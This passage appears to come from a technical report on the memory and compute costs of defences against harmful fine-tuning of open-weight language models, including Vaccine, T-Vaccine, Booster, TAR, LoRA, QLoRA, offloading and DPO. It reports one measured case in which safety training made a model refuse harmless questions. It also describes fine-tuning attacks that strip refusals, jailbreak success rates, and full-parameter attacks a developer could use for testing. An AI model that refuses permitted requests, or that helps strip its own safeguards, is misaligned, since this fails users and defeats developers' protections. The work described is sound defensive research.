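Low-rank adapters cut gradients and optimiser state from 98 GB to 0.06 GB. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,120 GB for full-parameter fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-70B and 142 GB with rank-16 adapters, which fits the same calculation. The best-known figure comes from Hu and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that LoRA cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) still quotes it. But GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB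 as 16-bit weights alone, so that figure leaves practically no room for activations.

Training with LoRA still requires storing most activations, because the gradient for an adapter in the first layer must be backpropagated through every frozen layer above it. Activation memory grows with batch size, so LoRA saves a smaller share of the total for larger batches. With 9.1 GB of activations per 2,048-token sequence, LoRA cuts total memory by 81 per cent for a batch of one (from 121 GB to 23 GB) but by only 38 per cent for a batch of 16 (from 258 GB to 160 GB).

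*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a measurement for Llama2-7B at a batch size of one, in which low-rank adapters cut memory from about 60 GB to 23 GB. The optimiser state shrank by about 25 GB and the gradients by 14 GB, while the adapters added about 2 GB. The 60 GB starting point is much lower than 112 GB, probably because the optimiser stored its averages in 16 bits and kept no master copy. At 23 GB, the run just fits on an RTX 4090 and leaves no room for a defence.

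### Why time falls by a third at best

Full-parameter fine-tuning of an n × n weight matrix takes 3n² multiply-and-add operations per token. The forward computation, the gradient of the layer's input and the gradient of the weights each take n².

LoRA doesn't compute a gradient for the frozen weight matrix, but it adds computation for the adapter matrices A and B. For an n × n weight matrix and adapters of rank r, Thinking Machines put the total at 2n² + 6nr multiply-adds per token, compared with 3n² for full fine-tuning. With n = 4,096, LoRA needs 67 per cent as many operations as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 79 per cent at rank 256. Small adapters therefore need roughly the 4N operations per token given earlier, instead of 6N.

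In practice, LoRA often saves less than a third of the training time, and it makes some runs slower. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 at 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full-parameter fine-tuning, so LoRA cut the time per token by a quarter. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three models with 0.3 to 1.5 billion parameters on an A100 and found that the forward and backward passes together took 11 to 47 per cent longer with LoRA than with full-parameter fine-tuning. These timings leave out the optimiser's weight update, which takes longer in full-parameter fine-tuning, so the gap over a whole step would be smaller.

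The adapters do little arithmetic but make the GPU read and write the large activation matrices again. Zhu and colleagues profiled one layer with n = 4,096 and found that the frozen matrix accounted for only about 60 per cent of the running time. Full-parameter fine-tuning of such a layer takes about as long as three large multiplications. LoRA needs only two for the frozen matrix, but the adapter raises the total to the equivalent of about 3.3. They wrote software that combines the adapter's small operations and made the adapted layers 1.27 times as fast on average, which would reduce the total to about 2.6. The adapter adds proportionally less time in wider layers, because the large multiplication grows with n² and the extra memory traffic only with n. That may be why LoRA sped up the fine-tuning of GPT-3, where n is 12,288.

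*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that LoRA adds operations to training. This seems wrong as a comparison with full-parameter fine-tuning, because the adapters add far fewer operations than LoRA saves by skipping weight gradients. But the paper's warning that the overhead is noticeable on a single GPU agrees with Ko's timings. A developer who has only a full-parameter timing should assume no speed-up from LoRA until a trial run shows one.

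### What adapters save in a defence

Adapters shrink the gradients and saved weights that a defence must store, because both contain one number per trained parameter. With rank-8 adapters on two matrices per layer, each gradient that Booster stores takes only 17 MB at 32-bit precision.

Low-rank adapters don't shrink Vaccine's disturbance, because it has one number for each layer output. *Targeted Vaccine* points out that calculating the disturbance also requires keeping activations and gradients for all layers. Adapters don't shrink the harmful batch's activations either, and these probably make up most of Booster's extra memory. Lowering the rank further hardly reduces these memory costs.

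The number of passes also stays the same. The table lists operations per token, assuming that all batches are equally long and that Vaccine's first pass skips the weight gradients.

| Method | Passes | Full-parameter | LoRA | Saving (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 6N | 4N | 33 |
| Vaccine | 2 | 10N | 8N | 20 |
| Booster | 3 | 18N | 12N | 33 |
| Vaccine with Booster | 4 | 22N | 16N | 27 |

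Booster takes three times as many operations as SFT in both columns, and with LoRA it still takes twice as many as full-parameter SFT.

Adapters could save more in the search for good settings. Zhu and colleagues train several adapters at once on one shared copy of the frozen weights, and their system ran 1.47 times as fast on average as a standard one. Five Booster runs with different values of λ and α could also share a base model, since the simulated attack changes only the adapters, but someone would first have to add Booster's extra passes to the software.

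### Storing the frozen weights in four bits

Once LoRA has removed the optimiser state for the frozen weights, the weights themselves are the largest fixed item in memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them in 4 bits each and trains 16-bit adapters on top. It spaces the 16 values that 4 bits allow to suit a normal distribution, which trained weights roughly follow, and gives each block of 64 weights its own scale. Compressing the scales too saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

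Dettmers and colleagues measured the memory used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a batch size of one. The 4-bit weights took 5,048 MB and the adapters took 26 MB. The gradients of the adapters' inputs took 567 MB, or 18 MB when the software recomputed activations instead of storing them. For a 65-billion-parameter model, this method reduced total memory from over 780 GB with full-parameter fine-tuning to under 48 GB.

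The GPU can't multiply directly with these 4-bit weights, so the software converts them back to 16 bits at every use. Dettmers and colleagues report no loss of speed compared with full-parameter fine-tuning. But the conversion is extra work that 16-bit LoRA avoids, and a defence repeats it in every pass.

No published cost table for Vaccine, Booster or RepNoise appears to use 4-bit weights, so these figures are rough estimates. Dettmers and colleagues' 65-billion-parameter model takes up 41 GB at 4 bits, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 44 GB, compared with 140 GB with 16-bit weights. This would reduce the earlier estimates for a model of that size from 255 GB to about 159 GB for SFT, and from about 300 GB to 203–210 GB for Booster. Booster would then fit on three 80 GB cards, whereas with 16-bit weights it barely fits on four. Its overhead relative to SFT would rise from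 17–20 per cent to 28–32 per cent, because 4-bit weights do not make the activations smaller. Developers would need to test whether protection trained on 4-bit weights survives when they merge the adapter into the 16-bit model.

### Variants that cost more than plain LoRA

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA, and some lose much of what it saves in time or memory. He et al. (2026) compared 20 variants using the same software. They measured time and memory for Llama-3.1-8B on one H200 GPU, using rank 8 and one 1,024-token sequence at a time.

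- Plain LoRA took 4 hours 42 minutes and 30.1 GB. The frozen weights account for about 16 GB of this.
- DoRA, which trains the size and direction of each weight change separately, needed 52.8 GB because it builds the full adapted matrix in every forward computation. Recomputing activations can reduce this.
- LoRAMoE, which puts several adapters in each layer and a router to choose among them, took 36 hours 31 minutes, nearly eight times as long as plain LoRA.

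The extra resources improved accuracy very little. When He and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method, the best variant solved 75.59 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and plain LoRA solved 75.51. Some variants did much better at a low learning rate, where LoRA-GA led plain LoRA by 11 points, but the lead disappeared once both had a suitable rate. They tested ordinary tasks, not defences, so a variant might still help with safety. But Booster on top of LoRAMoE could take more than 20 times as long as SFT with plain LoRA, and it would need to protect far better to justify the extra time.

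### Safety training through adapters

Two 2025 studies found that adapters can teach a model to refuse while doing less damage to its other abilities than full-parameter training. In one of them, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) made the models about as safe as full-parameter fine-tuning did and kept their mathematics, science and coding scores close to the original. Rank 1 was enough, and adapting only 16 middle layers was often enough too.

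The adapters in that study didn't necessarily save computing time. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained for ten passes through the data with LoRA and five with full-parameter fine-tuning. Each LoRA pass takes two-thirds as many operations, so the complete LoRA run takes a third more computation, although an earlier checkpoint may be good enough.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three ordinary instruction-following models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 refusals to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages.

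| Training | Jailbreak success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05 | 71.2 |
| Full-parameter, safety data only | 0.05 | 60.4 |
| Full-parameter, safety and general data | 16.25 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 70.2 |

The mixed run used 12,000 general examples as well as the 4,000 refusals, and still lost nearly ten points in mathematics. LoRA did better on both measures with a quarter of the data. If the examples were equally long and both runs made the same number of passes, LoRA would have needed about a sixth of the computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, full-parameter training on safety data alone cut the score on a general knowledge test from 54.5 to 9.3, partly because the model refused harmless questions. With LoRA, the score was 53.5. Mistral-7B's knowledge score fell by 6 per cent even with LoRA.

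The studies disagree about instruction-following models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA lost its advantage on these models, which they explain with the theory that LoRA works best when the ability to be preserved is complex. Mou and colleagues got their good results on instruction-following models. The studies used different training data and safety tests, so it is hard to tell which result would hold for a new model.

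Neither study fine-tuned the models afterwards to see whether the refusals survived. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested direct harmful requests, and Mou and colleagues tested jailbreaks, but resisting those is different from resisting harmful fine-tuning. The SFT model in the Booster comparison also learned its refusals through adapters, and fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, brought its harmful score to 33.7. Low-rank refusal training is a baseline that needs little compute and memory, but a developer still has to add a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

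*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* has direct measurements of memory, though for yet another kind of attack. Its models are classifiers, for example of film reviews, and the attacker adds misleading tokens to the end of the text. Each method trains the model against disturbances found in eight inner steps. The cheapest one freezes the model, trains a small low-rank correction to the internal representation at one layer, and finds its disturbances on a pruned copy of the model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on an H200:

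| What the method trains | Peak memory (GB) | Seconds per step | Success of a gradient-guided attack (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 56.44 | 0.65 | 10 |
| LoRA adapters | 51.18 | 0.86 | 35 |
| A correction at one layer | 14.77 | 0.57 | 26 |

The LoRA method used only 9 per cent less memory than the full-parameter one and was slower. It also disturbs the input embeddings instead of a middle layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate LoRA's effect. But it shows that a method that trains under 1 per cent of the parameters can use nearly as much memory as one that trains them all. The correction at one layer probably needs so little memory because the backward computation can stop early. That correction protected the model unevenly. Attacks with random tokens succeeded against it 38 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent or less for the other two methods.

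### Whether a low-rank defence prepares a model for larger changes

When Booster trains adapters, its simulated attack changes only those adapters, but an attacker with the released weights can change every weight in the model. The defence may therefore have prepared the model only for small, low-rank changes.

Some evidence suggests that low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning change a model's weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke the trained weight matrices down into their separate directions and found very different structures after the two kinds of training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured stable rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to a change. After full-parameter safety training of a 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank of the change was between 40 and 100 in most layers, even though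 a rank-1 change could achieve the same safety. A simulation that uses a rank-32 adapter can't produce a change with a stable rank that high.

The simulated attack step is also limited to a few directions at the start of training. He and colleagues show that an adapter's gradient is a compressed version of the full gradient. While the adapter's B matrix is still zero, a rank-32 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 columns can follow only the part of the full gradient that lies in 32 random directions, which on average contains 0.8 per cent of the gradient's squared length. The directions become less random as the adapter trains, but a full-parameter attack is never restricted in this way.

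Hosted fine-tuning services can probably avoid the problem by allowing only adapters, but that doesn't help developers who release their models' weights.

Another reply is that attackers have little use for high-rank changes. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full-parameter fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. They estimate that text carries about one bit of information per token and that a model can store about two bits per parameter. A hundred harmful examples of 200 tokens each would carry about 20,000 bits, while a small adapter with 4.2 million parameters could store over 8 million. So an adapter is probably enough for an attacker. But the defender also has to stop other kinds of attack, and blocking low-rank attacks doesn't show that a full-parameter attack would fail.

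The Vaccine experiments are better evidence against this objection. Huang and colleagues merge the first adapter and attack through a new, randomly initialised one, so the attack starts in different directions from those the defence trained in. Vaccine still lowered the harmful score, so its protection carries over to some changes outside its own adapter. Vaccine also disturbs the layer outputs, and the rank of the adapters doesn't restrict those disturbances. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Booster. But the new adapter is also low-rank, so these experiments don't test full-parameter attacks.

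A developer planning to release weights can test the defended model with a full-parameter attack. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 20 passes over 1,000 examples of 200 tokens would take about half a GPU-hour on H100s at 10 per cent utilisation. The attack needs at least 112 GB of memory, so it requires two 80 GB GPUs even if the defence ran on one.

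## Fitting a defence on smaller hardware

LoRA leaves the frozen weights and nearly all the activations on the GPU, which is still too much for many cards. In the *Targeted Vaccine* experiments, for example, Vaccine peaked at 34 GB on Llama2-7B, while an RTX 4090 has 24 GB. A developer whose run does not fit can train fewer layers at a time, store fewer activations, split the model across several GPUs or keep part of the data in the computer's main memory. These methods reduce different parts of the GPU's memory use, so it helps to know which part is too large.

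### Training fewer layers at a time

Vaccine disturbs the output of every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* tested whether this is necessary by disturbing only the first few layers of Llama2-7B, then gradually adding more. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, with about 20 layers, and rose to 23.75 with all 32. The paper also found that the loss on harmful answers had small gradients in the last ten layers, and concluded that those layers matter little for safety.

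Their method, T-Vaccine, picks a few layers at random for each step and favours those with large harmful gradients:

1. Every 200 steps, run a pass on a batch of harmful examples and record the length of the gradient at each layer's output.
2. Divide each length by the sum over all layers. The result is the layer's probability of selection.
3. At every step, draw eight layers with these probabilities and freeze the rest.
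4. Run Vaccine's two passes on a safe batch, but disturb and update only the eight selected layers.

Training on 2,000 safe examples took 4,000 steps, so the harmful pass ran only 20 times. The next table gives the results after an attack with 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, 10 per cent of them harmful. All runs used rank-8 adapters and batches of 10.

| Method, on Llama2-7B | Peak memory (GB) | Harmful score (per cent) | Accuracy (per cent) |
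|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.76 | 30.94 | 95.0 |
| Vaccine | 34.25 | 23.75 | 92.0 |
| RepNoise | 45.28 | 26.55 | 93.0 |
| TAR | 45.50 | 19.16 | 94.2 |
| T-Vaccine | 23.45 | 14.97 | 92.4 |

T-Vaccine needed 32 per cent less memory than Vaccine and protected the model better. When the attack used a mathematics task, T-Vaccine's harmful score was 17.96, compared with 34.33 for Vaccine, at the same accuracy. With 40 per cent harmful data, the scores were 48.30 for T-Vaccine and 59.88 for Vaccine. T-Vaccine therefore offered little protection at that level, since the model still gave unsafe answers nearly half the time.

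The results on three other models are less uniform.

| Model | Memory, Vaccine (GB) | Memory, T-Vaccine (GB) | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, Vaccine | Harmful score, T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.35 | 16.84 | 68.26 | 34.13 | 25.55 |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.24 | 23.51 | 11.58 | 4.59 | 4.02 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.15 | 23.87 | 2.59 | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Memory use fell on every model, by 15 to 41 per cent, but only Gemma became clearly safer than with Vaccine. The two methods differ by about 0.6 percentage points on Vicuna and 0.3 on Qwen2. If the test used 500 prompts, as the original Vaccine test did, those gaps amount to about three answers on Vicuna and one or two on Qwen2.

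The number of layers per step is a setting that the developer can adjust. These figures are again for Llama2-7B.

| Layers per step | Peak memory (GB) | Harmful score (per cent) | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.97 | 20.36 | 92.2 |
| 8 | 23.45 | 14.97 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 25.19 | 14.17 | 92.4 |
| 12 | 26.99 | 15.77 | 92.8 |
| 15 | 29.80 | 14.37 | 91.6 |
| 17 | 29.97 | 14.17 | 91.2 |

Each additional layer, up to 15, takes about 0.9 GB of memory. The harmful score barely changes from eight layers upwards, and the small differences probably mean nothing. Raising ρ, the size of the disturbance, from 4 to 5 lowered the score from 19.76 to 10.56, but at 6 the score rose to 16.57. These jumps suggest that a single result can be off by several points.

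*Targeted Vaccine* presents its method as the only one in its comparison that can train a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card. But the experiments ran on a 48 GB A6000, and a peak of 23.45 GB would leave only about half a gigabyte free on the smaller card. One batch of longer examples could use that up. Using five layers would leave 3 GB free, and the score of 20.36 is still better than Vaccine's.

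The paper reports no training times. T-Vaccine probably takes nearly as long as Vaccine, or about twice as long as SFT, because the forward computation still goes through every layer and the backward computation has to reach the lowest selected one. If all 32 layers were equally likely to be selected, the lowest of the eight would on average be about the fourth, so the backward computation would go through 29 layers. Training also has to store some activations from the frozen layers among those 29. This may be why training only a quarter of the layers roughly halved the memory not taken up by weights, from about 20 GB to 9 GB.

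Nobody appears to have tried this kind of sampling with Booster or RepNoise. It could weaken Booster, because the simulated attack would change only the selected layers, while a real attacker can change all of them.

### Recomputing or compressing activations

Gradient checkpointing stores only a few activations during the forward pass, usually the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software recomputes that layer's other activations from its stored input. For one 2,048-token sequence on Llama2-7B, the stored inputs take 0.54 GB and the activations of the layer being recomputed take 0.29 GB. Storing all the activations would take 9.1 GB.

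Recomputing activations adds one forward computation, or 2N operations per token. This raises full-parameter SFT from 6N to 8N and LoRA from 4N to 6N, so a LoRA run can take up to 50% longer. A defence repeats the extra computation in every pass, which raises Booster with LoRA from 12N to 18N. If long harmful examples cause Booster's peak memory use, as seems likely, the software could recompute activations only in the two harmful passes, for a total of 16N.

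*CARE-LoRA* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested partial recomputation on Mistral-7B with LoRA. Recomputing 8 of the 32 layers lengthened a training step from 2.26 to 2.46 seconds, or 9 per cent. Memory peaked at 25,992 MiB, compared with an average of 29,214 MiB for plain LoRA across the three tasks tested. At the same rate, recomputing all 32 layers would add about 35 per cent to the step time.

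Checkpointing could also bring plain Vaccine under 24 GB. Weights take up about 14 GB of its 34 GB peak, and if most of the rest is activations, checkpointing would cut the peak to roughly 17 GB. Vaccine would then need 12N operations per token instead of 8N, so T-Vaccine is probably faster on a small card.

The recomputation must exactly repeat the original forward computation. Vaccine's software must therefore keep adding the disturbance until the backward computation has finished, and Booster's must not restore the original weights before then. Otherwise the gradients will be wrong, possibly without any error message.

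Checkpointing does not reduce the memory used by weights, gradients and optimiser state. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test on an H200 with batches of 1 to 1,024 sequences. Checkpointing made memory use grow more slowly with batch size, but full-parameter training used a lot of memory even with a single sequence.

Another option is to store activations in compressed form. If X is the input to a rank-r adapter, updating the adapter's matrix B requires only the product XA, which has r numbers per token, but updating A requires all of X. Zhang and colleagues' method stores XA and a small matrix that approximately reconstructs X from XA. With rank-16 adapters, it used 24,949 MiB of memory on average and took 1.02 times as long per step as plain rank-8 LoRA. LoRAct, which compresses each activation matrix separately, used 25,186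 MiB and took 1.38 times as long. Both methods had about the same accuracy as plain LoRA.

These were ordinary tasks, and a defence may be more sensitive to approximate gradients. The method from Zhang and colleagues approximates only the gradient of A and computes the gradients that pass from layer to layer exactly. Vaccine calculates its disturbance from the layer-to-layer gradients, so the approximation should not affect it. Booster is riskier because it subtracts two harmful gradients that may be nearly equal, and a small error in each could be large compared with the difference. Nobody seems to have tested either combination.

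Training without backward computation saves even more memory. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) describes a refinement stage that uses only forward computations to estimate how to change the weights. Its memory use peaked at 26,421 MiB, compared with 82,024 MiB for the ordinary safety training before it, and it added 152 seconds to that training's 1,147. The developer still needs hardware that can run the safety training. The reported gains include resistance to quantisation and random noise, which are different from harmful fine-tuning.

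### Splitting the model across GPUs

Rajbhandari and colleagues' splitting method, ZeRO, has three stages. Stage 1 divides the optimiser state among the GPUs, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the weights. PyTorch's equivalent of stage 3 is fully sharded data parallel (FSDP). The table shows how much memory each GPU needs, excluding activations, to train all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model.

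| GPUs | Stage 1 (GB) | Stage 2 (GB) | Stage 3 (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 63 | 56 |
| 4 | 49 | 38.5 | 28 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 26.3 | 14 |

With stage 3, two 80 GB cards have enough memory for SFT and some activations. The extra data that a defence stores can also be split across cards. Full-parameter Booster, including its additional gradients and copy of the weights, needs about 154 GB before activations, or 38.5 GB on each of four cards.

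Stages 1 and 2 save almost no memory with small adapters, which have few gradients and little optimiser state to divide. Stage 3 still helps because it divides the frozen weights, leaving 3.5 GB on each of four GPUs. Each GPU also processes only its own share of the batch. Booster's peak of 57.86 GB for ten examples includes roughly 44 GB besides the weights, or 4.4 GB per example. A GPU processing three of the ten examples would need about 17 GB in total, so four 24 GB cards could probably run Booster.

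Splitting the work across several GPUs can accidentally change a defence. Booster divides the harmful gradient by its total length before it moves the weights. If each of four GPUs holds a quarter of the gradient and scales that quarter separately, the simulated step comes out about twice as long as intended. To get the total length, the software has to add up the squared lengths from all the GPUs and take the square root. Vaccine needs the same correction when the GPUs share a batch. A developer can check for this error by running a small model on one GPU and then on several, and comparing the step lengths.

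*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports training Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, using stage 3 on eight 80 GB A100s. TAR calculates a defence loss at several points along a simulated attack. Running one backward computation at the end would require storing the activations from every point, so the researchers computed each gradient immediately and added it to a running sum. Each GPU keeps only its own part of the sum, so this step needs no additional communication.

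### Moving the optimiser to the CPU

A developer with a single GPU can also use the computer's ordinary memory, which is usually much larger than the GPU's. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on one 32 GB card this way. With the card's memory alone, the largest model that fitted had 1.4 billion parameters.

Their method leaves the heavy computation on the GPU. The work in the forward and backward computations grows with both model size and batch size, whereas the work of updating the weights grows only with model size, so a slower processor can manage it. Each step goes as follows:

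1. The GPU runs the forward computation with its 16-bit weights. Nothing moves.
2. During the backward computation, the GPU sends each gradient to ordinary memory soon after computing it, while it continues with the remaining layers.
3. The CPU updates the 32-bit master copy and Adam's two averages, which never leave ordinary memory.
4. The CPU converts the new weights to 16 bits and copies them to the GPU.

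For a 7-billion-parameter model, offloading moves 84 GB of optimiser state and master weights from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory, about 98 GB of which must be free. It also moves most of the 14 GB of gradients, leaving only a small buffer on the GPU for those being sent. The GPU still holds 14 GB of weights, the buffer and the activations.

Each step moves 14 GB of gradients to the CPU and 14 GB of weights back to the GPU. At 25 GB per second, this adds about 1.1 seconds unless the transfers overlap with computation. The update itself takes longer. Ren and colleagues measured 1.03 seconds for 4 billion parameters and 2.41 seconds for 8 billion on two server CPUs, which suggests about 2.1 seconds for 7 billion. Newer CPUs may be faster.

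Offloading slows training proportionally less when batches are larger. Ten sequences of 512 tokens take about 1.1 seconds of computation on an H100 at 20 per cent utilisation. Offloading would lengthen the step to about 4.3 seconds if no transfers overlapped with other work, or 3.2 seconds if all of them did. With 80 sequences, computation takes 8.7 seconds and offloading adds at most 37 per cent. Checkpointing can free memory for larger batches.

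Ren and colleagues also offer an option in which the GPU starts the next step with the old weights while the CPU is still computing the update, so each update arrives one step late. This made training 1.12 to 1.59 times as fast with small batches and did not harm the final results on two ordinary training tasks. The effect of this delay on a defence is unknown.

In practice, the overlap is far from complete. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, trained GPT-2 with ZeRO-Offload and found the GPU idle for about a third of the time. Their system lets the GPU work directly on some layers in ordinary memory while it loads others. It was on average 1.32 times as fast as existing offloading systems, and at most 1.68 times as fast.

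With a defence, the number of transfers depends on how the software handles the extra gradients. If Booster sends all three gradients to ordinary memory, the CPU has to calculate the moved weights and send them to the GPU, then send the updated weights at the end. These five transfers of 14 GB each take 2.8 seconds. Computation takes 3.3 seconds and the update takes 2.1, so a step would take an estimated 8.2 seconds if none of these overlap, a little under twice the 4.3 seconds for offloaded SFT. Booster's relative overhead would be lower than usual because the slow CPU update happens only once per step. Standard offloading software would need changes to work this way.

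Few defences appear to use CPU offloading. TAR does, because it needs one optimiser for the defence and a new one for each simulated attack. According to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the software moves the defence's optimiser to the CPU before it creates the attacker's. The description of the implementation doesn't give the time this takes or the memory it saves. If the optimiser keeps two 32-bit numbers per parameter, it takes up 64 GB for this 8-billion-parameter model, or 8 GB on each of the eight GPUs. Moving 8 GB out and back would take about 0.6 seconds, which is probably very little compared with an attack of 64 training steps. No measurements of Vaccine, Booster or RepNoise with CPU offloading seem to exist.

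### What is worth offloading with LoRA

LoRA's optimiser state is so small that ZeRO-Offload would save almost no memory. Most of the memory holds the frozen weights, the activations and any extra copy of the model that the defence keeps, such as a reference model or a stored attack. Patcher, the defence in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, keeps a stored attack on the GPU and needs 25.7 per cent more memory than SFT.

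Activations are a poor choice for offloading. For one 2,048-token sequence on Llama2-7B, offloading and retrieving 9.1 GB of activations takes 0.73 seconds, while recomputing them takes about 0.15 seconds on an H100 at 20 per cent utilisation. A developer can combine the two methods by offloading only the layer inputs that checkpointing stores. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) reports that this slowed training by a factor of up to 1.2 for models with small hidden sizes and had little effect at hidden sizes of 32,000 and above. Llama2-7B's hidden size is 4,096, so its training would probably slow down, and the offloading would save only half a gigabyte per sequence.

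Frozen weights never change, so the GPU doesn't have to send them back, but it must load them for both the forward and the backward computation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 28 GB per pass. A defence repeats this loading in every pass, while the CPU update happens once per step.

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, each pass would load 280 GB and take at least 11.2 seconds. With checkpointing, the computation for ten 512-token sequences takes about 10.9 seconds, so loading and computation could overlap almost completely. Booster's 10,000 updates would then take about 93 hours and need one 80 GB card instead of the five in the earlier estimate. This is a best case, because Yao and colleagues measured considerable idle time. Storing the weights in 4 bits looks better. They would take up 35 GB at half a byte each, or about 44 GB by the earlier estimate, which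 was scaled up from a measured model. Activations would add roughly 8 GB with checkpointing, so in either case the run should fit on the same card without loading any weights from ordinary memory.

### An order for trying the remedies

For a LoRA run, it makes sense to start with the changes that add the least time and affect the defence least:

1. Process fewer examples at once and add up the gradients before each update. Booster has to add up the whole harmful gradient before it moves the weights. Vaccine limits the disturbance for a batch as a whole, so processing ten examples one by one with the same ρ would make each example's disturbance about three times as large. Reduce ρ to compensate.
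2. With Vaccine, switch to T-Vaccine and start with eight layers. With other defences, skip this step.
3. Turn on checkpointing, at first only for the passes that cause the peak.
4. Store the frozen weights in 4 bits, and test the protection again after merging the adapter.
5. Split the weights across several GPUs with stage 3, if more cards are available.
6. Offload the frozen weights only if the run still doesn't fit.

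Full-parameter training needs a different order of memory-saving steps, because neither smaller batches nor checkpointing reduces the 112 GB that a 7-billion-parameter model takes up before activations. If there are enough GPUs, the first step is to split that memory across them. With only one GPU, the developer can move the optimiser to the CPU and use checkpointing to fit the largest practical batch. If the computer has less than about 100 GB of free RAM, the only realistic options are LoRA or a smaller model.

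## Choosing a preference objective with or without a reference model

Most of the defences described so far teach refusals through SFT, with one safe answer to each harmful prompt. Developers can also train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In safety training, the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer refuses and the rejected one complies. The best-known objective for such pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. This comparison takes extra GPU memory and computing time.

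The rejected answers matter because SFT does not penalize them. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter OPT model on only the preferred answers from a public dataset, and the rejected answers became more probable along with the preferred ones.

### Where the reference model enters the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from RLHF, which trains a separate model to score answers and then maximises

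average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model. The best possible model for this objective satisfies

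reward(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The developer can therefore skip the scoring model and train directly on pairs. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

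where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of a refusal by 5 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 15, with β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

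### What the reference model costs

A 7-billion-parameter reference model takes 14 GB for its 16-bit weights. It needs no gradients or optimiser state, and the software can discard its activations immediately. Its forward computation raises the work per token from 6N to 8N operations in full-parameter training and from 4N to 6N with LoRA, the same increase as with checkpointing.

The reference computation adds a modest number of GPU-hours. With 20,000 pairs and 500 tokens for each prompt and answer together, one pass through the data covers 20 million tokens. The reference computation takes about 0.4 GPU-hours on H100s at 20 per cent utilisation, and the rest of a LoRA run takes about 0.8.

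The rejected answers can add more compute than the reference model does. If the rejected answers are as long as the refusals, training on pairs processes twice as many tokens as SFT on the refusals alone. With LoRA, DPO then takes three times as many operations as SFT, and a preference objective without a reference model still takes twice as many. Harmful answers are often longer than refusals, which would increase both ratios.

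The rejected answers can also take more memory than the reference model. The standard software puts the chosen and rejected answers in one batch, so it holds the activations for both at once. On Llama2-7B, ten rejected answers of 512 tokens add about 23 GB of activations, while the reference model takes 14 GB. Checkpointing reduces those activations to little more than 1 GB of stored layer inputs, so the reference model then takes more memory than the rejected answers.

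### SimPO and ORPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the comparison with the reference by the average log-probability per token. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, their loss is

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's.

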